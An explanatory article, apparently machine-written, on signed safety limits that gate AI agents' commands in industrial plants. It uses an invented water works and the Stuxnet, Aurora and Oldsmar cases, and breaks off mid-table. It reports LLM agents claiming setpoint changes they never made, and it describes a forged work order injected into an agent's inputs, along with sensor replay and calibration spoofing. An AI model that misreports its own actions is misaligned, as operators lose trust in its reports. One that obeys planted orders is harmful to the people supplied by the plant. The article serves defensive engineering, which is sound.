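# Cryptographically signed safety limits for AI agents in industrial control

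## What is to be guaranteed, and the equipment involved

Cryptographically signed safety limits are bounds on what an AI agent may command in an industrial plant. Engineers write the bounds into a file, authorized approvers sign it digitally, and a component between the agent and the machinery checks every command against it. An *agent* here is an AI system that reads plant data and issues commands. Its instructions may come from people, documents or other software. Because these instructions can be mistaken or forged, the limits must be stored where the agent cannot alter them.

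In an invented example, 1,000 m³ of water flows through a water works every hour. A pump adds caustic soda, an alkali that makes the water less corrosive to pipes, at a normal dose of 10 milligrams per litre (mg/L). The chemical mixes with the water in a 500 m³ tank before the water goes to the town. The engineers allow doses from 6 to 14 mg/L. An agent runs the dosing, and a manager tells it to cut cost. The instruction is legitimate, and the obvious way to follow it is to lower the dose to 6 mg/L, which would save 96 kg of the 240 kg of caustic soda used each day at the normal dose. Some days later, a work order that nobody at the works wrote appears in the maintenance folder that the agent reads. It bears the site chemist's name, cites a laboratory result and specifies an immediate increase to 30 mg/L.

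Security specialists call this prompt injection. An outsider plants text in material that a model will read, and the model treats the text as an instruction. In their joint guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), other US bodies and the security agencies of six more countries list prompt injection among the risks that AI brings into plants. They also advise that large language models, the kind of AI behind most current agents, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there, because they may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false data.

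### From the agent to the pump

The agent controls the pump indirectly, by writing a *setpoint*, the target value for a control loop, into the plant's SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, the software that people or agents use to monitor and command many controllers. SCADA stores each measurement and setpoint, including the caustic dose, under its own name, called a *tag*. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, describes a typical arrangement in which a control centre polls its field equipment at fixed intervals, for example every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends new setpoints as required. At the water works, the setpoint goes to a programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, pumps and motors.

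A control loop repeatedly measures, compares and corrects. The PLC reads the water flow, 1,000 m³/h, and multiplies it by the setpoint of 10 mg/L to get a target of 10 kg of caustic soda an hour. A meter on the chemical line measures how much the pump delivers. If the meter reads 9.6 kg/h, the PLC speeds the pump up slightly and measures again. According to NIST, such loops repeat at intervals of milliseconds to minutes. The agent is outside the loop and only changes the setpoint, perhaps a few times an hour. A loop that is working correctly will therefore carry out a bad setpoint. Given 30 mg/L, the PLC calculates a target of 30 kg/h, which is the pump's full capacity, and runs the pump at full speed.

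The safety trip system, which the standards call a safety instrumented system, backs up the loop. Its sensors, logic and valves are separate from the PLC's, and it shuts the process down when a measurement reaches a dangerous value. At the water works, its sensor is at the tank outlet, and its logic closes a valve on the caustic line when the reading reaches 16 mg/L.

The trip would stop the forged order, but late. The tank holds half an hour's flow, so the concentration at the outlet lags behind the dose with a time constant of 30 minutes. If the dose jumps from 10 to 30 mg/L, the outlet concentration after t minutes is

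C(t) = 30 − 20·e^(−t/30) mg/L.

The concentration passes 14 mg/L after 6.7 minutes and 16 mg/L after 10.7 minutes, when the valve closes (assuming that the sensor and valve act instantly). With no more caustic soda entering, it takes another four minutes to fall back to 14 mg/L. By then, about 130 m³ of water above the engineers' maximum has left the tank. If nobody restarts the dosing, the concentration drops below the 6 mg/L minimum about half an hour after the trip. The trip therefore keeps the concentration from reaching the dangerous value but interrupts the treatment, and whoever forged the work order can forge another to interrupt it again. A limit on the command acts earlier by preventing 30 mg/L from becoming the setpoint, so the concentration in the tank does not change.

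### The guarantee

The file that states what the agent may command is the *limit record*, and the component that compares each command with it, and then passes, alters or refuses the command, is the *gate*. Together they are meant to secure the following:

> Every command that reaches the equipment is one that the limit record and the current plant state allow, whatever instructions the agent receives and whatever commands it issues.

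Let L be the limit record, x the current state of the plant, and A(L, x) the set of commands that L allows in state x. Then for every instruction i and every command c from the agent, the command u that reaches the pump satisfies u ∈ A(L, x). Neither i nor c appears in A(L, x), so even a persuasive work order cannot change which doses are allowed.

The guarantee covers "every instruction" because an agent or filter taught to recognise bad instructions would sometimes lack the evidence to do so. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, sorted test commands for industrial controllers by the information needed to judge them. Ten of the commands contained a claim of approval with nothing to support it, so a reader could not tell from the text whether the claim was true. The forged work order is of this kind. The guarantee does not require anyone to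 detect the forgery, since 30 mg/L is outside the range whether or not the site chemist asked for it.

The guarantee should include the plant state because the same command can be harmless in one state and dangerous in another. Suppose the works let its agent command the pump rate in kg/h instead of the dose. At a rate of p kg/h and a flow of Q m³/h, the dose is 1,000·p/Q mg/L, so the signed range allows 6 to 14 kg/h at full flow but only 3 to 7 kg/h at 500 m³/h. A command of 10 kg/h gives the normal dose at full flow and 20 mg/L at 500 m³/h. A fixed pump-rate limit that was safe at both flows would have to be the overlap of the two ranges, 6 to 7 kg/h, which leaves the agent almost no room to adjust the rate.

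Taukoor and colleagues prove that if a command is safe in one state and unsafe in another, a checker that sees only the command's text cannot judge both cases correctly. It receives the same input in both states, so it gives the same answer and is wrong in one of them. Guessing at random does no better on average. One example is opening a tank's inlet valve, which is safe when the tank is 50 percent full but unsafe when it is 96 percent full. They tested four open-weight language models on 15 such pairs, each with one command in two states that call for opposite answers. Without the state, no model could reliably tell the cases apart, even when given the plant's rules; one model allowed everything and another refused everything. With both the rules and the state, the models got 13, 11, 4 and 0 of the 15 pairs right.

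The models were small (7 to 24 billion parameters), and a stronger one might well do better on the second test, though no model can do better on the first. A plain program that applied the rules to the state values got all 15 pairs right, but the same rules had supplied the expected answers, so this only confirms that the inputs were sufficient. Still, it suggests that the gate should be a plain program, since comparing a number with a range that depends on another number doesn't require a language model.

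The guarantee also covers the command that "reaches the equipment", which is a stronger condition than checking what the agent sends. It fails if there is an *alternate path*, meaning any route by which a command can reach the pump without passing the gate. A setpoint also stays in force until another replaces it. If the agent sets 10 kg/h at full flow and the flow then halves, the dose doubles to 20 mg/L with no new command for the gate to check. If the setpoint is in mg/L, the PLC corrects for this by recomputing the pump rate from the measured flow. If the agent sets the pump rate directly, the gate must recheck the current setpoint whenever the flow changes.

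These guarantees limit how the equipment responds, not how the agent reasons. The agent may still believe the work order, request 30 mg/L twenty times and record in its notes that the dose is now 30. *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) reports similar behaviour on a real plant, an air-drying system of the type that serves industrial dry rooms. Language-model agents could change setpoints there only through a separate software layer. This layer checked whether the tag was on the list for that run, whether the value was in its permitted range, whether a person had recently written to the plant, and whether the change was too large or came too soon after the last. The layer wrote the value, read it back and logged it only after these checks.

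Over 14 live runs with no attacker involved, the agents sent the layer 61 commands, and it refused 25. Fifteen of those named a setpoint outside the run's list, nine exceeded the limit on cumulative change, and one was too large a step. In 11 cases the agent wanted to move the chilled-water setpoint, which it was not permitted to do. The request was reasonable engineering, because the plant's documentation advises adjusting that setpoint together with the one the agent was allowed to use. Joo and Kim had told the agents the goal but not the limits, which the agents had to learn from refusals; agents told the limits in advance would probably have had fewer commands refused. The controlled variable still reached its target band in 12 of the 14 runs, and no setpoint changed except through the layer.

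The agents' accounts of their own work were much less dependable. In at least four runs, they reported setpoint changes that they had not made. In one of these, the agent reported five changes during three hours and ten minutes in which it issued no commands, and for four of them it gave values it claimed to have read back. The layer's log is therefore the better source for finding out what happened at a plant like this.

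The guarantee also does not cover what the agent does inside the allowed set. If the agent at the water works is told to cut costs, it can go down to 6 mg/L and stay there for a year. If 6 mg/L turns out to be too little to protect the pipes, the gate has still worked as designed, and the error is in the limit record.

### Hard-coded limits and signed limits

Joo and Kim describe no signature on their layer's limits. Their runs show that a separate layer can keep an agent within its limits on one plant, but they don't show who else could have edited those limits. There are two broad ways to control such edits. One is to make the limit unchangeable, or changeable only by hand at the equipment. The other is to allow changes only with the approval of particular people.

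A steel stop on the pump's stroke adjustment that caps delivery at 14 kg/h is a hard-coded limit. So is a number in read-only firmware, the built-in program that the device itself cannot overwrite. NIST describes non-digital protections, such as pressure relief valves and rupture discs, that can keep a process safe when the digital system is down or corrupted. An intruder on the network cannot attack them, because they have no keys to steal and do not respond to messages.

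They also can't account for anything their designers left out. The stop at 14 kg/h holds the dose to 14 mg/L at full flow but lets it rise to 28 mg/L at half flow. Firmware can account for the flow, but not for a later decision to change the limit. If the raw water turns more acidic one spring and the chemists want 15 mg/L, somebody has to visit the pump with a spanner or replace a memory chip, and a utility with forty such works has to do this forty times. People who face that chore tend to set the limit generously in the first place or find a way around it.

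With signed limits, the authorised people issue a new record and every controller that receives it can check their approval for itself. The utility pays for this with new things to protect. Software has to do the checking correctly, and a thief who obtains the signing key can raise the limit without going near the pump. The two kinds of limit combine well for that reason, with the hard-coded one set wider and changed rarely. The water works has three bounds of different kinds on the same dose:

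| Limit | Value | How somebody changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed dose range | 6 to 14 mg/L | The authorised people sign a new limit record |
| Safety trip | 16 mg/L at the tank outlet | Engineers alter the trip system itself |
| Pump capacity | 30 kg/h, equal to 30 mg/L at full flow | Somebody fits a different pump |

### Hashes, keys and signatures

Suppose the controller receives the limit record as a file that includes the number 14. The controller needs a way to check that this is the number the engineers approved.

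A *hash* is a short string of fixed length that an algorithm computes from a file's contents. If an intruder changes the 14 to 30, the hash changes too, so a controller that holds the original hash can detect the edit. NIST suggests hashes for this kind of check, for instance on the baseline files that engineers use to restore a device. But anyone can compute a hash, so an intruder who replaces both the file and the stored hash will go unnoticed.

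A *digital signature* closes that gap with two mathematically linked keys. The chief engineer keeps the *private key* secret and uses it with the record's hash to compute the signature. Every controller holds the *public key* and uses it to check that the signature matches the record. With a sound signature algorithm and a long enough key, nobody can derive the private key from the public one in any practical time, so an intruder who reads everything in the controller still cannot sign a record that allows 30 mg/L.

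A *message authentication code* does a similar job to a digital signature, but uses one secret key that both sides share. It takes far less computation, which matters in plants because, as NIST observes, many older control systems lack encryption features and may have no computing power to spare for them. The shared key is a weakness for safety limits, because a controller that can check the code can also produce it. Anyone who extracts the key from one PLC can write a 30 mg/L record that every other PLC with the same key will accept.

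A *hardware key store* is a chip or sealed device that holds a key and signs internally, so the key never leaves it. If the chief engineer's private key is in one, malicious software on the engineer's laptop might get a false dosing limit signed while the device is connected, but it cannot copy the key and keep signing after the device is disconnected. The controller's public key is not secret, but it also needs protected storage, because an intruder who replaced it with a different public key could then sign any limit.

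The check is a program, and an intruder might replace it with one that accepts every record. *Verified boot* guards against this. When the controller starts, a small piece of code in read-only memory checks the signature on the next piece of software before running it, that piece checks the one after, and so on up to the program that enforces the 14 mg/L limit. Verified boot covers only what the controller loads at start-up, so it doesn't prevent attacks on the program's memory while it runs.

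If the controller finds a valid signature on the limit record, someone with the private key signed this exact file and nobody has altered it since. We can infer that the signer was the chief engineer only if nobody else has had the key. The signature does not show that the record is the latest one, because last year's signature is still valid today. The controller therefore needs a *version counter*, a number that can only rise, to detect old records. The signature also does not show that the flow meter reads correctly or that the pump has no alternate path.

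The signature also does not show that 14 is the right number. Suppose the chief engineer means to type 14, types 41, and signs. The signature is valid, so the controller accepts the record. When the forged work order arrives, the gate compares the requested 30 with the limit of 41 and passes the command. The pump runs at full capacity for nearly eleven minutes before the trip shuts off the caustic line.

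## Deciding the limits and the measurements they depend on

A valid signature would not catch a typing error that turned 14 into 41, so engineers have to get the numbers right before anyone signs them. They start from what could go wrong at the plant and derive conditions simple enough for a program to check. Many of those conditions involve a measurement as well as a command, so even a correct limit can fail to protect the plant if the measurement is wrong.

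### From a hazard to a checkable condition

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an established method for this, called STPA (system-theoretic process analysis). Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, then the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands each process and what information comes back. Then, for each command, they look for circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard.

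The handbook lists four ways a command can be unsafe. The controller may fail to give a command when the process needs it, give one that causes harm, give a suitable one too early, too late or out of order, or stop a continuous one too soon or keep it up too long. In the handbook's example, an aircraft's automatic brake controller is unsafe if it fails to brake after touchdown, brakes during a normal take-off, brakes too late after landing, or releases the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed. The same command can be safe or unsafe depending on the context, so analysts have to include the context in every entry. The entry for late braking gives the permitted delay as "TBD seconds" (to be determined). The analysis identifies the kind of limit the system needs, but someone who knows the physics has to supply the number.

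At the water works, the losses are harm to people who drink the water and damage to the pipes. The hazards are an outlet concentration that reaches 16 mg/L and one that stays below 6 mg/L. The agent has one command, the dose setpoint, and can misuse it in all four ways. It might leave the dose unchanged when the raw water turns acidic, set it to 30 mg/L, raise it a second time before the first increase has shown up at the outlet, or keep it high for a week when an afternoon would have been enough.

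The gate can refuse the excessive dose and the early increase, but it can't supply a command that the agent never sends, so the works also needs an alarm that calls an operator when the raw water is acidic. The week-long high dose involves no new command either, so the gate will catch it only if the limit record gives raised doses an expiry time.

The engineers have to turn a sound rule that no program can check, such as "Do not overdose the water", into one that a program can check, such as "Refuse any value of the caustic dose tag above 14 mg/L", which names a tag, a unit and a comparison. They also have to list the information the gate needs to apply each condition. The handbook does this for its aircraft brake controller, which must detect a skid in order to pulse the brakes and can do so from wheel speeds. At the water works, a waiting time between commands requires a clock, a daily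 total requires a memory of past commands that survives a restart, and a rule about water flow requires a flow meter.

### Seven kinds of limit

The engineers at the water works end up with seven kinds of limit.

| Kind of limit | Rule at the water works | Failure that calls for it |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute range | The dose stays between 6 and 14 mg/L | One extreme value, mistyped or forged |
| Step size | One command changes the dose by at most 1 mg/L | A sudden jump inside the range |
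| Waiting time | At least 10 minutes pass between changes | Many small steps in quick succession |
| Cumulative change | The dose rises by at most 3 mg/L in any 24 hours | A slow drift made of acceptable steps |
| Operating mode | The agent changes the dose only in normal production | A command that is harmless in production and dangerous during maintenance |
| Combination of tags | If the works adds a second pump, the two doses together stay within 14 mg/L | Values that are safe separately and unsafe together |
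| Order of commands | Dosing starts only after water is flowing | The right commands in the wrong sequence |

The operating mode matters because people sometimes work on open equipment. If a technician has opened the caustic line to replace a valve, the normal dose of 10 mg/L is enough to cause burns. The rule on combinations matters once the works fits a second pump, because two pumps with separate limits of 14 mg/L could together deliver 28 mg/L. Any of these values may also vary with the plant's state.

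PLC programmers already have rules for limits like these. *Secure PLC Coding Practices* (2021) lists twenty rules, including one that operators should be able to enter only values that are physically feasible in the process. Another, which Wypior explains in *The Top 20 Secure PLC Coding Practices. Part 8*, covers paired signals that exclude each other, such as "open" and "close" for the same valve. The program should never allow both at once, and it should impose a delay where rapid switching could damage the equipment. Many plants still leave such checks out. According to the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, an industry group, one common excuse is that PLCs don't need secure coding because their inputs come from a physical process and people assume they will stay in range.

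### The range and its margin to the trip

That assumption failed publicly in Oldsmar, Florida. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) follows officials' initial account. On 5 February 2021, an operator at the town's water plant, which serves 15,000 customers, saw the cursor move across the screen and raise the setting for sodium hydroxide (caustic soda) from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. The operator immediately reversed the change. Officials said it would have taken 24 to 36 hours to affect the supply. ASCE's *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021) reported that, according to city manager Al Braithwaite, alarms on the water's alkalinity would also have alerted staff in time.

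The public was therefore probably never in danger, but the software had accepted a value 111 times the normal one. Idaho National Laboratory attributes the loose setting to the plant's brackish groundwater, whose chemistry changes, so operators need a wide choice of doses. That explains a range several times wider than the one at the invented works, but it hardly explains a range that reaches 11,100.

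There may have been no intruder. Four days after the event, WaterISAC's *Considerations Regarding Oldsmar, Florida Water Treatment Plant Compromise* (2021) raised the possibility that an authorised user had meant to enter 110 or 111 and had not deleted the old trailing zeros. Typing 111 over the first digit of 100 gives 11100. Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023) reported that Braithwaite, by then the former city manager, called the episode a "non-event" caused by user error that year. The FBI told CyberScoop that it "was not able to confirm" a targeted intrusion (*Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?*). Braithwaite also said that the employee credited with catching the change had probably made it.

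A former city manager has reason to play down the event, and the FBI's statement doesn't rule out an intrusion. The county sheriff's office told CyberScoop that its case was still open. On this evidence, a keyboard mistake looks at least as likely as an attack. A range check would have worked in either case.

After the event, CISA's *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility* recommended protections built into the equipment, including the size of the chemical pump and reservoir. At the invented waterworks, a reservoir that held one day's normal supply, 240 kg, would be a crude physical limit on the total dose, because it would run dry after eight hours with the pump at full speed.

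The engineers can calculate the top of the signed range by working back from the trip. Let d be the dose, c the concentration at the tank outlet, Q the flow and V the volume of the tank. Then

dc/dt = (Q/V)(d − c).

The outlet concentration moves towards the dose, quickly when the gap is large and slowly when it is small. At 1,000 m³/h and 500 m³, and starting from 10 mg/L, the solution after t minutes is c = d − (d − 10)·e^(−t/30). The outlet reaches 16 mg/L after

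t = 30·ln((d − 10)/(d − 16)) minutes.

For the forged order of 30 mg/L, this gives just under 11 minutes. A dose of 20 mg/L takes 27 minutes, and a dose of 17 takes 58. A dose of 14 never gets there, because the outlet concentration can approach 14 but not pass it.

The engineers set the limit below the 15.9 mg/L that this reasoning allows, because the instruments have errors. The flow meter may read 5 percent high, which would put the true dose 5 percent above the setpoint. The meter on the chemical line may miss 3 percent of what the pump delivers, which would raise the dose another 3 percent. The trip's sensor may read 0.5 mg/L high, so the trip may act at a true concentration of 15.5. The highest setpoint that cannot cause a trip through these errors alone is therefore 15.5/(1.05 × 1.03), or 14.3 mg/L, which the engineers round down to 14. If they signed 15, an agent that obeyed the limit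 could still shut off the treatment when all three errors occurred together.

### Harm from timing

Some commands, such as "open" and "close", have no size that a range could limit, but they can still wreck a machine, as Idaho National Laboratory showed in March 2007. In its Aurora test, a diesel engine drove a generator connected to the grid through a switch called a circuit breaker. A generator's alternating voltage must rise and fall in step with the grid's before the two are connected. The testers opened the breaker, let the generator drift out of step and closed it again, so that the grid wrenched the shaft back into line. In *Common Questions and Answers Addressing the Aurora Vulnerability*, Zeller (2011) cites reports of twisting forces up to five times normal. The testers repeated the cycle more than a dozen times, until smoke poured from the coupling between the engine and generator,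 and the engine was scrapped.

Operators routinely open and close breakers, so a list of permitted commands would include both. The damage came from the interval between them. Zeller writes that traditional generator protection takes about 15 cycles of the alternating current to block a reclosing, which is a quarter of a second on a 60 Hz grid. The attack opens and recloses the breaker within that time.

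Specialists disagree about whether the test was fair. The generator's relay, which controls when the breaker may operate, had a synchronism check that blocks closing unless the voltage and frequency on the two sides match. Zeller says the testers disabled this check as part of the simulated attack. Power Magazine's *What You Need to Know (and Don’t) About the AURORA Vulnerability* says they disabled no such relay. Joe Weiss, who co-wrote that article, repeated the point in Control Global's *Not all cyberattacks are malware incidents* (2020), citing the test's designer as saying that the testers bypassed no protection and that the damage was done before the protection could act. Zeller worked for a relay manufacturer and argued that existing relay functions, properly applied, are usually enough, while Weiss and his co-authors were promoting add-on devices. The two accounts of the relay conflict,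 and neither article contains the records that would settle the matter. Both accounts, and a short summary from EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, agree that repeated opening and out-of-step closing did the damage.

Zeller recommends a delay before closing, a counter for close commands within a fixed period, and a synchronism check on every breaker that could connect the two sides. The delay gives the generator's own protection time to act, but it is weak by itself because a generator can drift slowly. If the generator runs 0.1 Hz faster than the grid after separation, it gains 36 degrees a second and is 180 degrees out of phase with the grid after five seconds. A five-second delay would then allow the breaker to close at the worst possible moment. The synchronism check covers both fast and slow drift because it compares the two sides directly.

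An attacker can also get around a delay on a single breaker where two breakers run in parallel. The attacker opens the circuit with one and closes it with the other, so neither receives a command that comes too soon. Zeller therefore wants the same logic on every breaker that can separate the generator from the grid. Similarly, an agent's limit record should apply a waiting time to the physical effect and cover every tag that can produce it.

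The checks can also go wrong. *A Tale of Two Out-of-Phase Synchronizing Events at BC Hydro* (2022) describes an accident at a Canadian utility, where a crew testing new equipment closed a breaker while its two sides were fully out of step, despite a synchronising relay. The crew blamed the disturbance on a small drift in the breaker's closing time, did not consider that the two sides might have been fully out of step, and carried on with the next test.

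### Harm from slow drift

At the water works the tank smooths out anything that happens within a quarter of a second, and the danger lies in changes over hours. Here the limits on steps, waiting and cumulative change work together. Take an agent that pushes the dose up from 10 mg/L as fast as the gate allows, and add the limits one at a time:

| Limits in force | Dose reaches 14 mg/L after | Outlet concentration after one hour |
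|---|---|---|
| Range only | One command | 13.5 mg/L |
| Range and step size | Four commands, a few seconds | 13.5 mg/L |
| Range, step size and waiting time | 30 minutes | 13.0 mg/L |
| All of these and the cumulative limit | 24 hours | 12.4 mg/L |

A step limit does almost nothing without a waiting time, because software can send four commands as easily as one. With a waiting time between steps, the same rise takes half an hour. The cumulative limit stops the rise at 13 mg/L after 20 minutes, and the agent cannot take the last step until the next day, when the first step drops out of the 24-hour total.

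After the ten-minute wait, the tank's outlet shows only 28 percent of a change in dose. A step of 1 mg/L therefore changes the outlet concentration by less than 0.3 mg/L in that time, which a noisy sensor might not register. The engineers could extend the wait to 90 minutes, when 95 percent of the effect is visible, but the agent would then need most of a working day to follow a change in the raw water. They keep the wait at ten minutes and rely on the cumulative limit to stop the agent from getting too far ahead of the sensor readings.

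Limiting how fast the dose can rise is useful even though 14 mg/L is an approved dose, because the signed range may be wrong. If the chief engineer has mistakenly signed a maximum of 41 mg/L instead of 14, and the other limits are correct, the gate still refuses the forged order to jump to 30 mg/L. An agent trying to reach that dose could get to 13 mg/L on the first day and 16 on the second, and would pass the trip value only on the third. A person would then have two days, rather than 11 minutes, to see on a chart that the dose keeps rising and ask why.

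### The way back

A cumulative limit that counts changes in both directions can trap the plant in a bad state. An agent that raised the dose from 10 to 13 mg/L would use up the day's allowance, and if 13 proved too high, the gate would block any reduction until the next day. The limit in the table therefore counts increases but not decreases.

That rule assumes that less caustic soda is always safer, which is untrue. Acidic or even neutral water can leach lead from old pipes and solder over time (Chemistry World, *Florida drinking water plant hack briefly raised sodium hydroxide levels 100-fold*, 2021), and water plants add caustic soda to prevent this. Suppose the agent cuts the dose from 10 to 6 mg/L in half an hour to save money. A chemist then finds the water too corrosive and wants to restore the dose to 10 mg/L. That requires an increase of 4 mg/L, but the gate allows only 3, so the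 town drinks underdosed water for another day.

The engineers solve this by writing the normal dose, 10 mg/L, into the signed record as a reference point. An increase counts towards the daily 3 mg/L allowance only where it takes the dose above 10 mg/L. The agent can therefore return to the normal dose from either side without using the allowance. Every new rise above 10 mg/L counts again, so the agent can't use these returns to get around the limit. The reference has to be in the signed record because an agent that could choose its own "normal" could make any rise look like a return.

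Other machines have the same ambiguity. The centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, normally spin at 63,000 revolutions a minute, above several critical speeds at which the rotor vibrates and may break. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes how the malicious program Stuxnet slowed them to 120 revolutions a minute and sped them up again, which took them through those speeds twice. A limit that always allowed slowing down would have let this through. In the Aurora test, opening the breaker was the first half of the attack, but protective relays also open breakers in an emergency. For each command, then, the engineers need to name the safe state and check the route to it, rather than assume that "down", "off" or "open" is safe.

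### When the reading is wrong

The gate can apply every one of these limits correctly and still let through a dangerous dose if a measurement is false. Say the flow meter reports 1,000 m³/h while the true flow is 400, and the agent asks for 14 mg/L, the highest approved dose. Going by the meter, the PLC runs the pump at 14 kg/h, and the water receives 35 mg/L. At the lower flow the tank's time constant lengthens from 30 to 75 minutes, so the outlet concentration is

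c = 35 − 25·e^(−t/75) mg/L,

which reaches 16 after about 21 minutes. If the outlet was already at 14 when the flow fell, it takes less than eight. Even the normal setpoint of 10 becomes a true dose of 25 mg/L and causes a trip after 38 minutes. The agent has done nothing wrong in any of these cases, and the limit record is correct.

The trip still works, because its sensor measures the concentration directly and doesn't use the flow meter. The gate can use an independent measurement too. *Secure PLC Coding Practices* recommends installing instruments so that different measurements can check one another, and Wypior adds that such cross-checks help maintenance staff find faults faster. At the water works, a program can predict the outlet concentration from the reported flow and the dose, then compare it with an outlet sensor's reading. With the false flow, it predicts 10.6 mg/L after five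 minutes, when the true value is 11.6 mg/L. After ten minutes the gap is 2 mg/L. A rule that raised an alarm and stopped further increases at a gap of 1 mg/L would act about a quarter of an hour before the trip.

Cross-checks of this kind can also use timing. Inst Tools' *#12 PLC Best Practices* recommends an alarm when an operation finishes much faster than the machinery allows, as well as when it takes too long. If a valve takes 30 seconds to open and its sensor reports "fully open" after one second, the sensor is faulty or someone is falsifying its signal.

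Readings can also arrive late or not at all, and *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2017) lists both problems alongside inaccurate measurement among the causes of unsafe commands. Each measurement in the limit record needs a maximum age, because a flow reading that was accurate an hour ago may be useless for approving a dose now.

### What a signed reading proves

A meter with its own private key can sign each reading, so an intruder on the network cannot change 400 to 1,000 on the way to the gate without invalidating the signature. If each message also includes a counter or the time, the intruder cannot pass off an old reading as a new one. Both protections are worth having, because otherwise anybody with access to the cable can choose the plant state that the gate uses to make its decision.

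As with the limit record, though, the signature proves where the number came from, not that it is correct. A meter will still sign a wrong value if its electrodes have scale on them, its calibration is bad, or somebody has connected its sensing wire to a signal generator.

Stuxnet used false readings at more than one point in this chain. Langner's analysis distinguishes two attacks. The earlier and more complex one targeted the Cascade Protection System at Natanz, which closed off failing centrifuges and released gas when the pressure rose too high. The malicious code placed itself inside the controller, between the electrical inputs and the plant's own program. At the start of an attack it recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and then replayed them in a loop. Operators saw normal values, and software alarms received the same false data. The plant's own program kept running on the recording,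 but its outputs no longer reached the valves. Meanwhile, the attack code shut valves so that gas flowed into the centrifuges and could not leave.

A separate gas-release valve on each group of centrifuges should still have relieved the pressure, because a small dedicated controller operated it. Langner thinks, "with some uncertainty left", that the attackers prevented this by changing the controller's calibration, the correction table that converts the sensor's electrical signal into a pressure. With a false table, the controller would read any signal as normal pressure and never open the valve.

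Signatures would have stopped only one of these two tricks. If the sensors had included a counter in each signed reading, and a separate gate had checked the readings, the gate would have rejected the 21-second loop at the first repeated message. The false calibration would still have passed, because the device that converted the sensor's genuine signal would have signed "normal pressure" with a valid key. A signature protects a reading only from the point where a device signs it, so everything before that point needs other protection.

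In the later attack, on rotor speed, the attack code suspended the plant's own program, which would normally have updated the speed values in the controller's memory. Langner notes that, contrary to common belief, this attack did not replay any data. Any monitoring software would have gone on reading the last speeds from before the attack, which looked right because rotor speed hardly changes in normal operation. A maximum age for readings would catch this if the timestamp came from the sensor itself. Langner points out that staff in the hall could have heard the attack if they had taken off their ear protection, because whole groups of 164 centrifuges were slowing almost to a stop. CISA and its partner agencies similarly advise plants to train staff to check AI output against other sources, including vibration sensors and their own senses.

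The number of centrifuges Stuxnet destroyed remains unclear, because Langner could not establish how many controllers it infected and the machines at Natanz often broke anyway. But the code shows that the attackers meant to take over the measurements the protection depended on.

### Several sensors and a vote

With two flow meters, the gate can detect a fault but can't identify which meter is wrong. If one reads 1,000 m³/h and the other 400, either could be faulty. With a third meter, the gate can take the middle value. Readings of 1,000, 400 and 405 give 405, and one faulty meter can never push the result outside the range of the two good ones.

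Taking the middle reading protects against errors in both directions. Taking the lowest would make the PLC pump less, which could lead to underdosing. If a meter wrongly reported 400 at full flow, for example, a setpoint of 10 mg/L would produce a true dose of 4 mg/L, below the minimum.

The benefit of voting among three meters depends on their failing independently. If each has a 1 percent chance of reading falsely at a given moment, and the faults are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong together is 3(0.01)²(0.99) + (0.01)³, or about 1 in 3,400. If one fault in ten instead affects all three meters at once, as an error in their shared firmware could, those faults alone create a 1 in 1,000 chance that the meters are wrong together. Adding a fourth and fifth meter of the same model would not reduce that chance.

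An attacker can make otherwise independent faults happen together. At Natanz the attackers also had to falsify the pressure sensors where gas entered and left the system, because blocked valves would have produced alarming readings there. Langner writes that this took little extra effort because these sensors used the same products and logic as the ones on the release valves. If three identical meters at the water works take the same password, anyone who learns it can falsify at least two of them and control the majority vote.

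It helps if the instruments work on different principles and different people maintain them. The works could combine an electromagnetic meter on the inlet pipe with an ultrasonic one downstream and an estimate from the power that the main water pumps draw. The estimate is less precise than a meter, but an error of 10 percent is tolerable because the estimate only has to distinguish 1,000 from 400. The vote has to take place outside the agent's reach and, preferably, outside the PLC that the agent commands, because three instruments are of no use if one compromised program reads all of them and reports the result.

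### Scaling and calibration

Many industrial sensors transmit their reading as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps. The PLC converts this current to a physical value using two stored numbers, which for a flow sensor are the flows at 4 mA and 20 mA. At the water works these are 0 and 2,000 m³/h, so a true flow of 400 m³/h produces 7.2 mA. If somebody changes the upper number from 2,000 to 5,000, the PLC converts the same 7.2 mA to 1,000 m³/h, and an approved 14 mg/L again becomes 35 mg/L.

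An agent with permission to change the flow meter's scaling could break the dose limit without sending a dose above 14. It could do so without bad intentions. For example, an agent told to reconcile the flow meter with last month's billing data might conclude that the scaling was off and change it. Every setting that affects the measurements the gate receives therefore has to be off the agent's list of tags, including scaling and calibration, units, the averaging time of each filter, and the "force" function with which engineers replace an input by a fixed value during maintenance. The agent may report that a meter seems to be drifting and propose a new value, and a technician can then compare the meter with a reference instrument before changing anything.

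Some of these settings can go into the limit record next to the limit that uses them, so that the people who approve 14 mg/L also approve the 2,000 m³/h it depends on. Others are stored in the instruments, where a technician changes them with a handheld tool, and a signature on the record does not protect them. The works relies instead on a locked cabinet, a write-protect switch on the meter and regular comparison with the other sensors.

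## Choosing where the limits are enforced

After setting the limits and securing the measurements, the engineers must decide which component will enforce the limits. A command from the agent first goes to a *tool server*, a program that offers the agent functions such as "set dose" and turns its requests into plant commands. The command then travels through SCADA and the plant network to the PLC, which controls the pump through a *drive*, the electronics that set the motor's speed. A check could go at almost any of these points, or in the agent's own instructions. The table lists the options in order from the equipment back to the agent.

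| Place | What it can check | When it acts at the water works | Who can change it | What gets around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical stop or pump size | Pump rate | At all times | Somebody with tools at the pump | A fall in water flow, which raises the dose at the same pump rate |
| Drive or valve firmware | Motor speed or valve position, and how fast it changes | Within milliseconds | Anyone who can reach the device's settings | A changed setting |
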